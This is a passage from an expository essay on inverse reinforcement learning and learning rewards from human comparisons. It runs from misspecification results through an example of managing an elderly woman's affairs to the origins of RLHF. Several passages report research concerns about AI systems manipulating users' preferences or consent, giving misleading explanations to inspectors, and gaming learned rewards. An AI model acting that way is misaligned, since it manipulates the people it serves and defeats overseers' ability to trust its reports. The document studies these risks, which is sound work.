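Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. They assumed unlimited data and asked whether the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one, or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

| What the machine assumes about the person | Best policies are right if the person | Full ranking is right if the person |
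|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | fits the assumption exactly | (never guaranteed) |
| Boltzmann-rational | sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximises causal entropy | (no simple condition) | maximises causal entropy, with any amount of randomness |

The Boltzmann model is therefore much safer than assuming optimality, and a wrong guess about how random a person is doesn't harm the ranking. But the model finds the best policies only if its condition holds in every state. Alice at the doughnut shop and the commuter who wrongly thinks the fast road is jammed both violate that condition, because each usually takes the worse option in at least one state.

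All of these models are sensitive to small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. It proves that any such error, however small, can lead to an inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one.

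An extreme case of shaping in the two-state task shows how this can happen. The agent's discount factor is 0.9, but an observer who thinks it is 0.89 might infer these rewards for moves:

| Move | Inferred reward | Best choice at 0.89 | Best choice at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 11 | | ✓ |
| A to B | 100 | ✓ | |
| B to B | 1 | ✓ | |
| B to A | −88 | | ✓ |

With a discount factor of 0.89, these rewards explain the behaviour perfectly. With the agent's real discount factor, maximising them means going to A and staying there, which is actually the worst thing to do.

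An observer who considered only rewards for states could not have inferred this bizarre reward. The 2024 paper suggests that such restrictions might avoid some of its negative results, provided they don't exclude the true reward. Engineers can often justify such a restriction for a road network, but nobody knows which restriction is safe when the reward has to cover everything a person cares about.

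The same paper proves that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees a distance below 1 if the observed policy can be even slightly wrong. In the two-state task, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 goes to B 50.2% of the time if B pays 0.01 more than A, and 49.8% if it pays 0.01 less. A measurement error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The same error would not reverse it for an agent that goes to B 71% of the time. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible person, but it does not show that inference usually fails.

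Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They too found that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the reward, but their proof uses a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the machine recorded. Excluding such cases, they proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \big\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi\big) \Big]$$

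Here θ\* denotes the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. The divergence D_KL measures how far the assumed action probabilities π̃ are from the person's actual ones, π\*. Improving the model of the person therefore lowers the upper limit on the error in the inferred reward.

The guarantee requires that the data single out one reward, so it does not address the ambiguity behind the 2024 results. It also requires a condition called strong log-concavity, with c measuring its strength. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition. The guarantee is weak when c is small. At c = 0.01, for example, the multiplier is 200.

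The researchers tested the prediction on small grids and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Ten people played, and most misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers moved the machine's model of the player from near-optimal play towards the way these people really played. This is encouraging, but each test had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad in the game and the value of reaching the goal on the grids, and a person's values have far more.

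The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between reward parameters, which can be tiny even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, as with 0.01 and −0.01 above. They acknowledge that better measures exist.

Villin and colleagues added another conditional guarantee in November 2026. If an expert acts as though pursuing a reward close to the true one, the learned reward transfers to new conditions about as well as the expert's own behaviour does. The guarantee covers an expert who is slightly wrong about a task's objective. But the same nearby reward has to explain the expert's behaviour under all the conditions considered, and it may not be able to do so when the expert procrastinates or holds a false belief.

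### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann still hoped that preferences could be learned from enough data and a few modest assumptions about the planner and the reward. They call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as rational or worth wanting and cannot come from observation alone.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the theorem and, like one of Shah and colleagues' methods, learns the planner from tasks with known rewards. This adds the kind of assumption the theorem requires, because somebody has to say what people wanted in those tasks. The paper cites earlier work that estimated drivers' skill by assuming they did not want to hit obstacles.

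Hardly anyone would object to the weak assumption that people don't systematically choose what they like least. It rules out the possibility that someone who eats cake every evening does so because she hates it. But it doesn't distinguish a woman who loves cake from one who would rather lose weight and gives in every evening. Most disputes about people's real preferences are like this, and settling them takes a more contestable assumption.

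Even if that assumption were right, it would not settle what a machine should do about a person's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine maximising the true reward of an imperfectly rational person increases that reward by taking decisions away from them. Their framework can describe this as overriding the person, but it cannot represent self-determination as worth protecting.

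Another reply is that people routinely judge one another's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but the theorem applies to people too, so observers who agree about what someone wants must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Their agreement is good evidence that usable assumptions exist, and a machine could try to learn them from human judgements. It would then have to assume that the judges are right, which is safer for mistakes such as forgetting a password than for questions on which cultures differ.

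What people say they want is also behaviour, and Christiano's complete table already includes how the person would answer every question. "I love cake" fits both an honest cake-lover and a cake-hater whose planner gets everything backwards, including speech. To use the statement as evidence, a machine has to assume that people usually mean what they say and know what they want. This assumption is reasonable for cake, but less so for Bob's smoking if he is in denial about what it does to him.

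*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) builds such an assumption into an algorithm. The robot works out which features of a task a person seems to have neglected in their first demonstrations, and asks for new demonstrations that attend to them. It then gives those features a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the original ones. This assumes that people demonstrate a preference reliably once someone has drawn their attention to it. Steinhardt and Evans discuss the broader idea of trusting the choices people make after careful reflection.

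A machine could also examine how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has the winning hand. These goals lead to the same call through different calculations, so an observer who could read the calculations might tell which goal she has. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only evidence from behaviour. But the observer would need to know what each step in her thinking stands for, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that for a human Alice this means working out what the "symbols" in her brain refer to.

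## Engineering assumptions that do not carry over to human values

Learning someone's values from their behaviour is hard partly because we don't know how much of the behaviour reflects preferences and how much reflects mistakes. When IRL worked in robots and on road maps, engineers had also chosen a task with a clear end and listed what mattered in it, and they could discard bad results. Few of these conditions hold outside engineering.

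Parking is a good test case for these assumptions. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) inferred from a few demonstrations how a driver trades off competing objectives, then used those trade-offs to steer a robotic car through a car park. Suppose a machine applies the same approach to Ruth, who is 80. It has to learn how to manage her money and arrange her care from decades of bank statements, letters and medical records.

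### Knowing what matters

In the car park, engineers supplied the list of features, and the algorithm only had to find their weights. Small gaps in such a list do little harm. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward includes something the features can't express, the extra loss is at most proportional to the size of the missing part. With γ = 0.9 and a missing part between −0.01 and 0.01 per step, the learner loses at most an extra 0.2 out of a possible 10.

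Nobody has such a list for Ruth's life, and the missing part may be large. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a machine that keeps shifting limited resources to raise an objective that includes only some of the things a person values. If this process settles, everything the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose Ruth has £300 a month for heating, medicine and train tickets to see friends, and each is worth the square root of what she spends on it. She does best by spending £100 on each, for a total value of 30. A machine whose objective includes only heating and medicine spends £150 on each and nothing on trains, and the total falls to about 24.5. The paper also gives conditions under which the loss can be as large as you like, provided the omitted item can fall far enough.

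One remedy is to add features. Abbeel and Ng note that a learner with a separate feature for every combination of state and action can represent any reward. But their guarantee requires more demonstrations as the number of features grows, and Ruth can provide only one lifetime of them.

Recent methods try to find out which features matter. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to infer from a person's demonstrations and instructions which parts of the situation are relevant, then trains the reward to ignore the rest. *Robots That Know What to Ask* measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Someone who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright holds it at nearly the same angle every time, while its distance from a laptop varies. That variation could mean that they don't care about the laptop or that they weren't thinking about it, so the robot asks for new demonstrations.

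*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot show a person two movements and ask which is better, rather than request another demonstration, since someone who struggled to demonstrate something may struggle again. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person attended to and discards its estimates for the ones they neglected. It then asks about the neglected features and tells the person what to look at. In simulations where the robot could ask only a few questions, discarding those estimates improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard way of choosing questions. In a user study, discarding the estimates and telling people what to look at each helped, and doing both worked better than either alone.

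A similar method might notice that Ruth always pays her rent on time but phones her sister irregularly, and ask about the sister. But it first needs a list of candidate features. Each simulated task had eight, of which four mattered. A language model could suggest hundreds for Ruth and would probably include friends, but it is less likely to include something peculiar to her. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that many values are not measurable features at all. Judging whether an action was helpful, for instance, requires working out what the other person was trying to do. Similarly, a camera that can measure the distance to a laptop cannot measure whether a carer treats Ruth with dignity.

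### Knowing what the person did

A robotic car records every turn of the steering wheel, and its engineers know how the car responds. *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal posted online, points out that IRL algorithms often don't specify how a machine would turn raw observations into a record of a person's actions and the alternatives they had. For example, Ruth's medical records show that she saw no doctor in March. She may have chosen not to go, but she may instead have forgotten or failed to get an appointment, and neither of those is a choice.

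The machine's description of the current state also has to include the parts of the past that still matter. For a car, position and speed are nearly enough. But if Ruth promised her late husband that she would keep his garden, a description of her present health and bank balance leaves out the promise. As Tan and colleagues note, an ordinary reward function can't easily express a wish to keep that promise unless the designers thought to include it in the state.

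In the discussion of the online proposal, a researcher at CHAI, Russell's centre, denied that its members expected to find one true utility function by running IRL, saying "we aren't even investigating that plan". The correction is fair because assistance games rely on lasting uncertainty and on interaction. But a machine in an assistance game must still recognise Ruth's actions before it can learn from them.

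### A task with an end

A parking task ends when the car is in its space. Engineers can leave the driver's savings, health and friendships out of the reward because, short of a crash, nothing the planner does in the next two minutes is likely to affect them.

Tan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. People doing these tasks can usually say how much quality is worth in money, or comfort in time, so a single number can sum up their preferences. If that number is slightly wrong, a machine with a limited scope can still do harm, but the harm tends to stay local. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed representation of human values is enough to keep advanced AI aligned, but also thinks fixed objectives are often adequate for tools that do a bounded task under outside supervision.

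Managing Ruth's affairs has no such boundary. If the machine saves money on taxis, she sees her friends less, which may affect her health and the care she needs next year. Designers could learn separate rewards for shopping, investing and care. Tan and colleagues think this may work for sufficiently bounded systems, but warn that a machine could increase its reward by manipulating which context applies. For example, it might count Ruth's physiotherapy as leisure if cutting leisure reduces its reward less than cutting care.

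### A demonstrator who can do the task

A driver who demonstrates parking has usually parked thousands of times, and engineers can discard an attempt that scrapes a wall. Ruth has chosen her pension only once, and she has no previous experience of being 80. Even researchers who model human error usually assume that the person's policy stays the same over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and tries to infer the reward of someone who is still learning how to pursue it. For Ruth, that could mean treating her investments at 30 as weaker evidence of what she wants than her investments at 60.

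Ruth's remaining errors raise the problem of unknown irrationality. Tan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, and giving more weight to decisions they thought about for longer. This would help by giving less weight to a phone contract that Ruth signed in a hurry, but it would wrongly give more weight to a pension she chose after weeks of studying bad advice.

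### One person, or people who agree

In robotics, several demonstrators can be an advantage if they share a reward. The people involved in Ruth's care do not share one, since Ruth wants to stay at home and her daughter wants her to be safe.

The usual way to combine such preferences rests on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences fit a utility function, that everyone has the same beliefs about what will happen, and that the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers. If the machine also follows the standard axioms of rational choice, it must maximise a weighted sum:

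$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and behaviour can't supply them either, because it doesn't reveal the units of anyone's utility. In this example, three weights on the daughter's utility lead to three different decisions:

| Option | Ruth | Daughter | Sum, daughter × ½ | Sum, daughter × 1 | Sum, daughter × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home alone | 10 | 0 | **10** | 10 | 10 |
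| Home with a carer | 6 | 5 | 8.5 | **11** | 16 |
| Care home | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | **20** |

Harsanyi argued for equal weights, reasoning that someone who didn't know which person they would be should assign the same probability to being each one. But equal weights are meaningful only once somebody has put the two people's utilities on the same scale.

Tan and colleagues point out that equal weighting may be wrong even if preferences can be measured on a common scale. Those most affected by a decision often know most about its effects, and some claims justify a veto regardless of the total. Most people would probably give Ruth a veto over where she lives. Tan and colleagues also reject the aim of building a single AI to maximise the combined preferences of everyone in society. They think the calculation is intractable, that no developer has an incentive to build such a system impartially,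 and that the system would concentrate too much power.

### Preferences that stay the same

A driver's parking preferences hardly change during an afternoon of demonstrations, and the planner does nothing to change them, but moral judgements are less stable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that recurred in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

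Some participants came to rely on fewer factors, while others seemed to vary at random. A machine should arguably follow a change of mind that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but the two can look alike in a person's answers. Models trained on the least stable participants had error rates 5% to 16% higher than models of the stable ones, and their predictions got worse over time. This was after two weeks, while Ruth's records cover decades.

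The harder problem is that a machine can cause the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, extend the MDP so that the person's reward depends on a mental state θ, which the machine's actions can alter. A natural objective is to satisfy people as they are at each moment, by maximising the expected total of

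$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + R_{\theta_2}(s_2, a_2) + \dots$$

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first step has a reward of −100. But seeing them makes him like them, so each later step has a reward of +100. Over any period longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total reward is to convert him. A machine that scores Ruth's contentment every day has a similar incentive to persuade her that she doesn't miss her friends.

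Satisfying people as they were at the start has its own problems. If the designers learned Bob's reward after his conversion, the machine would keep showing him conspiracies and would reconvert him if he recovered. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine loyal to his original ambition pushes him into it and keeps him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and all of them either permit harmful influence or are too cautious to be much use:

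| Preferences the machine serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Any influence counts as good if the person approves afterwards |
| Those the person had at the start | The machine locks in old views, or makes the person miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the machine | The machine can't help the person improve on that path, and may still influence them |
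| Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often the machine can only do nothing |
| Those at the present step, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the machine can't plan ahead |
| One set that the designers choose as correct | The designers may choose wrongly, and serving it can still change the person |
| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may rate the machine as worse than inaction | Often the machine can only do nothing |

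An assistant can influence what its users agree to, so asking their permission does not solve the problem. Spizzirri describes an assistant that becomes close to its users because trusting people are easier to assist. They then agree to things they would once have refused. A user who lets such an assistant move her savings has consented in the ordinary sense, but the assistant produced the trust that led her to consent.

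Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Two papers from July 2026 focus instead on how preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* proposes measuring how AI systems affect the formation of preferences and deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* studies populations, and warns that an assistant aimed at a user's current preferences fails to allow for later changes in the user or in society. Both concerns apply to Ruth, but somebody still has to decide which influences on her are acceptable.

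### Inspecting the result

Abbeel and Ng chose their driving policies by inspection. A team working on parking can run each policy in simulation, try the best one in an empty car park, and discard it if it drives badly. Because the team can recognize good parking, an odd inferred reward doesn't matter much.

Nobody can run Ruth's next ten years several times and keep the best version. A poor investment plan may look sensible for most of that time, and an inspector can't judge it without knowing what Ruth wants, which is what the machine was supposed to find out. An accountant could still veto the sale of her house, but a plan that spends slightly too little on train tickets every month would be much harder to notice.

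An inspector who asks the machine to explain a decision may be misled. Spizzirri warns that a capable system could give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its decision. With a parking planner, the engineers can ignore the explanation and watch how the car parks.

### Doing only as well as the expert

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds whatever the true reward weights are, but only because the learner matches the expert's feature totals. A parking planner is still useful if it performs no better than the expert it learned from.

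The main reason to give Ruth's affairs to a machine is to do better than she could, and then the proof no longer applies. Suppose her own choices produce 20 units of savings and 10 visits from friends, and the machine's plan produces 40 units and 5 visits. With weights w_s on savings and w_v on visits, she gains

$$20\,w_s - 5\,w_v$$

This is positive only if a unit of savings is worth more than a quarter of a visit. An error in the weights made no difference when the machine only matched her totals, but now it determines whether the plan helps or harms her.

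A machine that does better than Ruth will also face situations she never did, such as choosing among financial products too complicated for her to have considered. Spizzirri goes further, arguing that a capable system changes the world its values came from, until words such as "honesty" and "consent" no longer mean quite what they meant in the training data. This seems right for systems that millions of people use, though an assistant working for one person would change much less. A designer could avoid the problem by having the machine do only what Ruth would have done, but it would then repeat her mistakes and help her little when she faced something new.

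### Whether preferences are the right target

Relaxing these assumptions might produce a much better estimate of Ruth's preferences, but some critics think even a perfect estimate would be the wrong goal.

**People do not always endorse what they do.** Ruth might give money to a charity out of conviction, on a whim, because her neighbours do, or because she misread the letter. Spizzirri argues that no amount of data about her choices can establish what she ought to choose, or what a machine ought to do for her. One reply is to assume, as assistance games do, that she has a utility function, and to use the data only to estimate it. Spizzirri answers that this assumption is itself a claim about values. He is right, but a human carer who learns what Ruth wants has to make similar assumptions. His argument therefore rules out learning values from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann had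 already done, but leaves open whether behaviour plus a good assumption is enough.

People often respond to that assumption by suggesting that the machine serve the preferences Ruth would have if she were better informed and had thought for longer. This works for the misread letter, but Tan and colleagues call it a partial solution because people also adapt their wishes to what is available. If Ruth asks for very little because she has always had very little, she has made no factual mistake for the machine to correct.

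**Some values may have no common measure.** For any two options, a utility function either ranks one higher or rates them equal. Tan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. That person may prefer neither, without regarding the two as equal. Ruth may feel the same about independence at home and safety in a care home. If the two were exactly equal for her, a £10 discount on the care home should make her choose it, but it would not. Yet if she does choose one, an IRL algorithm will treat her choice as evidence of the rate at which she trades independence for safety.

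Assistance games have the same difficulty because they model uncertainty about which utility function Ruth has, which Spizzirri distinguishes from uncertainty about whether she has one. Researchers can instead score each value separately and keep every option that no other option beats on all of them. Spizzirri objects that the machine must eventually act, so it has to apply hidden weights, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking every time is impractical. Tan and colleagues prefer asking. They argue that a good assistant helps the person make an informed choice and stays neutral about which option is best.

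Asking Ruth is practical for a decision like moving into a care home, which she may face once. For groceries, she can make trade-offs easily, and a single number is enough. Spizzirri's objection is most serious for small decisions that add up to a large one. A hundred cancelled taxis could end her independence without anyone having asked her, because each cancellation is too minor to discuss.

**Roles and norms may matter more.** Tan and colleagues propose aligning a machine with the standards of its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general assistant, these include admitting uncertainty about what a person wants, leaving room for their values to change without manipulating them, and refusing to harm others on their behalf. This helps in the case of Ruth's family, because someone who manages Ruth's money owes her duties that her daughter's wishes, however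 strong, don't cancel.

Standards can also conflict. Spizzirri argues that written principles can state a conflict without resolving it, as when a system is told to be helpful and harmless. He also thinks regular updates only replace one fixed target with another, and wants machines whose understanding of values develops through continuing interaction with people. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is achievable. It would also be risky for Ruth, because a machine that can revise its understanding of values can make that understanding worse.

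Under Tan and colleagues' proposal, an assistant still has to infer what each person likes. IRL would then supply evidence about Ruth within limits that other people had set. But one of the proposal's standards is that her values can take priority over her immediate requests. To follow it, the assistant has to tell her considered choices from her lapses, and it can't do that from her behaviour alone.

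## Why comparisons replaced demonstrations

An assistant that can't separate Ruth's considered choices from her lapses could show her two plans for next month and ask which is better. It would still have to interpret her answer, but she can give it in seconds, without living through either plan. Between about 2011 and 2020, researchers who wanted machines to learn what people want mostly switched from watching people act to asking them for comparisons like this one. The method came from robotics, where engineers had found some behaviour very hard to demonstrate.

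### The robot demonstrates and the person judges

An engineer may know what a large swarm of small robots should achieve together but not what each robot should do, so she can neither write a reward for a single robot nor show it how to behave. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), the robot demonstrates a behaviour instead, and the expert says only whether it is better or worse than earlier ones. The algorithm learns a score from these rankings and uses it to search for a better behaviour, which the robot demonstrates next. In a simulated maze, with a program playing the expert, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 without the learned score.

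Akrour and colleagues described this as a variant of inverse optimal control, a method from control engineering that is related to IRL. They pointed out one advantage, which is that the robot can always perform what it demonstrates. This avoids the problem in Christiano's example, where the machine couldn't collect the star.

A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) had the program choose demonstrations that would make each ranking as useful as possible. On two small simulated problems, driving a car up a hill and planning a course of cancer treatment, it matched Abbeel and Ng's IRL method after about 15 rankings. IRL needed fewer rounds, but it started with a full expert demonstration, while each ranking supplied one bit of information.

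*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz et al., 2012) set out a formal framework for the new field, and *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth et al., 2017) describes many variations on it. Zucker et al. (2010) learned from comparisons between states, and Wilson et al. (2012) used comparisons between trajectories. Kupcsik et al. (2015) taught a robot arm to hand a bottle to people who were sitting still or running past. Comparing whole trajectories is easiest for the person, who can look at the outcome, but the algorithm then has to work out which moments made one trajectory better.

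Most of these methods needed hand-designed features, a policy with few parameters, or a model of the environment. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) removed the need for a model in tasks with continuous movement. Researchers began using large neural networks a year later.

### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the method into AI safety. They worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and they connected the difficulty of writing reward functions to concerns about machines whose objectives don't match people's values. Their method repeats four steps:

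1. The agent acts, at first randomly, and the program cuts short clips from its behaviour, each one to two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers that they can't tell.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to score each moment, so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise these scores, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

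The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If the clips have total scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If clip 1 scores 5 and clip 2 scores 3, the gap is 2 and the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 1/1.135, or about 88%. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The formula is also Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to 1.

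Training adjusts the network to make the person's choices as probable as possible. If the person picks the clip to which the model gave an 88% probability, the scores hardly change. If they pick the other clip, training pushes the two scores together about seven times as strongly (0.88 against 0.12).

The plain formula implies that people almost never make a mistake when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues thought that people make some careless mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so they assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random. This lowers the prediction for a gap of 2 from 88% to 84%, and the prediction never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

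"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" collected comparisons throughout training. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not learn to score, so the same rally went on indefinitely.

### Backflips, simulated robots and Atari games

To test the method, the researchers hid the true reward from the agent and used it only to measure the result. They then tried the method on three behaviours that had no reward function.

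| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, but usually below training on the true reward |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg of a two-legged robot | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
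| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | about 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time |

Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time. In the tasks with a hidden reward, people spent between 30 minutes and five hours judging less than 1% of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing.

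They also tested a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with more true reward. With 1,400 of its comparisons, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward itself. The learned reward may have been easier to follow because it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. On most robot tasks, human judges were at least half as efficient as the simulated one, and sometimes equally efficient. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat one trained on the true reward. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. Small differences in the results with human judges mean little, because each result comes from a single run.

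### Judging what nobody can demonstrate

Christiano and colleagues chose their approach because they wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, let non-experts do the teaching, handle large problems, and use little of people's time.

The backflip is good evidence that people can judge behavior they can't demonstrate. Hardly anyone could control a one-legged robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed on its foot. The judge still has to understand the clip. The researchers suggest that the short clips of Q\*bert were confusing, and they asked contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

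The evidence on non-experts is weaker than it looks, because the contractors had detailed instructions. For the one-legged robot, they had to judge movement to the right first and use height only to break ties. They were partly applying a reward that the researchers had already described. The researchers themselves judged the backflip and the other new behaviours.

Christiano and colleagues also found that people were much more consistent when comparing two clips than when scoring each one.

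### Going beyond the demonstrator

A popular argument for comparisons, that a machine learning from demonstrations can't do much better than the demonstrator, is too strong as a general rule. Wirth and colleagues' survey makes this argument about IRL, on the grounds that every trajectory comes from the expert and the learner gets no feedback on anything new. Yet Syed and Schapire's driving program and Stanford's helicopter both outperformed their demonstrators, though the program needed to know in advance which features were good, and the helicopter team needed a pilot whose mistakes varied.

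*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) showed that a ranking can replace this knowledge. Its method, T-REX, starts with poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It cuts matching snippets from pairs of demonstrations and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a network to give a higher total reward to the snippet from the better demonstration. It then trains a new agent on the learned reward. The ranking also rules out the all-zero reward, which would score every demonstration the same.

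For each of eight Atari games, the researchers recorded 12 playthroughs by partly trained programs and ranked them by true score. They then repeated the test with rankings from paid online workers, who compared videos in pairs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of workers' comparisons | T-REX, workers' comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
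| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when given true rankings, and in five when given the workers' noisier comparisons. With true rankings, it also beat the best of 12 human novices in three games out of five. In tests on simulated robots, the researchers instead ranked the demonstrations by the order in which a learning program had produced them, and this usually worked about as well.

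A high score doesn't prove that the learned reward was right. In Q\*bert, the reward matched the true score poorly, and the agent did well because it found a repeatable trick for luring an enemy off the edge. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, the agent scored nothing. Still, the results support the basic argument that demonstrations of varying quality show what improvement looks like, and that a learner can sometimes extrapolate beyond the best of them.

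### A simpler calculation

Comparisons also make the reward easier to compute. Maximum-entropy IRL has to sum over every path the person could have taken, but a comparison has only two options, so the sum has two terms. Brown and colleagues point out that this turns learning the reward into an ordinary classification problem that needs no access to the MDP. Akrour and colleagues had also noted that their method, unlike IRL, did not solve a reinforcement learning problem with a model in every round. Christiano and colleagues did not give easier computation as a reason for using comparisons.

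Learning from comparisons saves the most computation relative to the methods of 2000 to 2008. Guided cost learning and GAIL had already replaced solving the full forward problem with small alternating updates. A machine also still has to learn a policy, however it learns its reward.

Neural IRL did badly on video games, however. Brown and colleagues gave GAIL better demonstrations than T-REX received, but GAIL still failed to learn a good policy for any of the eight Atari games. For researchers who wanted to train large networks from raw images, this result was probably more persuasive than any theorem about identifiability.

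### Demonstrations and comparisons together

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to imitate an expert player's demonstrations, then improved it using comparisons between clips of its own play. In most experiments, a program that knew the true score judged the clips. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, and the agent did better than the human expert in two, Pong and Enduro.

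Demonstrations helped most in games where an agent is unlikely to discover good play by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress, since a judge can't prefer a clip of something the agent never does. Demonstrations also carry more information than comparisons, which Ibarz and colleagues estimate supply only a few hundred bits an hour. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. But in Enduro, where the expert played poorly, demonstrations made the agent worse.

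Comparisons replaced demonstrations as the way to define good behavior, but demonstrations still gave the agent a competent initial policy.

### The first language models

None of the four reasons in the 2017 paper concerns text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which Christiano co-wrote, argued that people often express complex information about values in language, so learning rewards for language should help make reinforcement learning practical and safe in the real world.

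Ziegler and colleagues started with a language model already trained on large amounts of text. With only 5,000 comparisons, they trained it to continue passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For summaries they used 60,000 comparisons, and the resulting models copied whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant introductions. The judges liked these summaries, but the researchers suspected that the judges were relying on simple rules of thumb, which the models had learned to satisfy.

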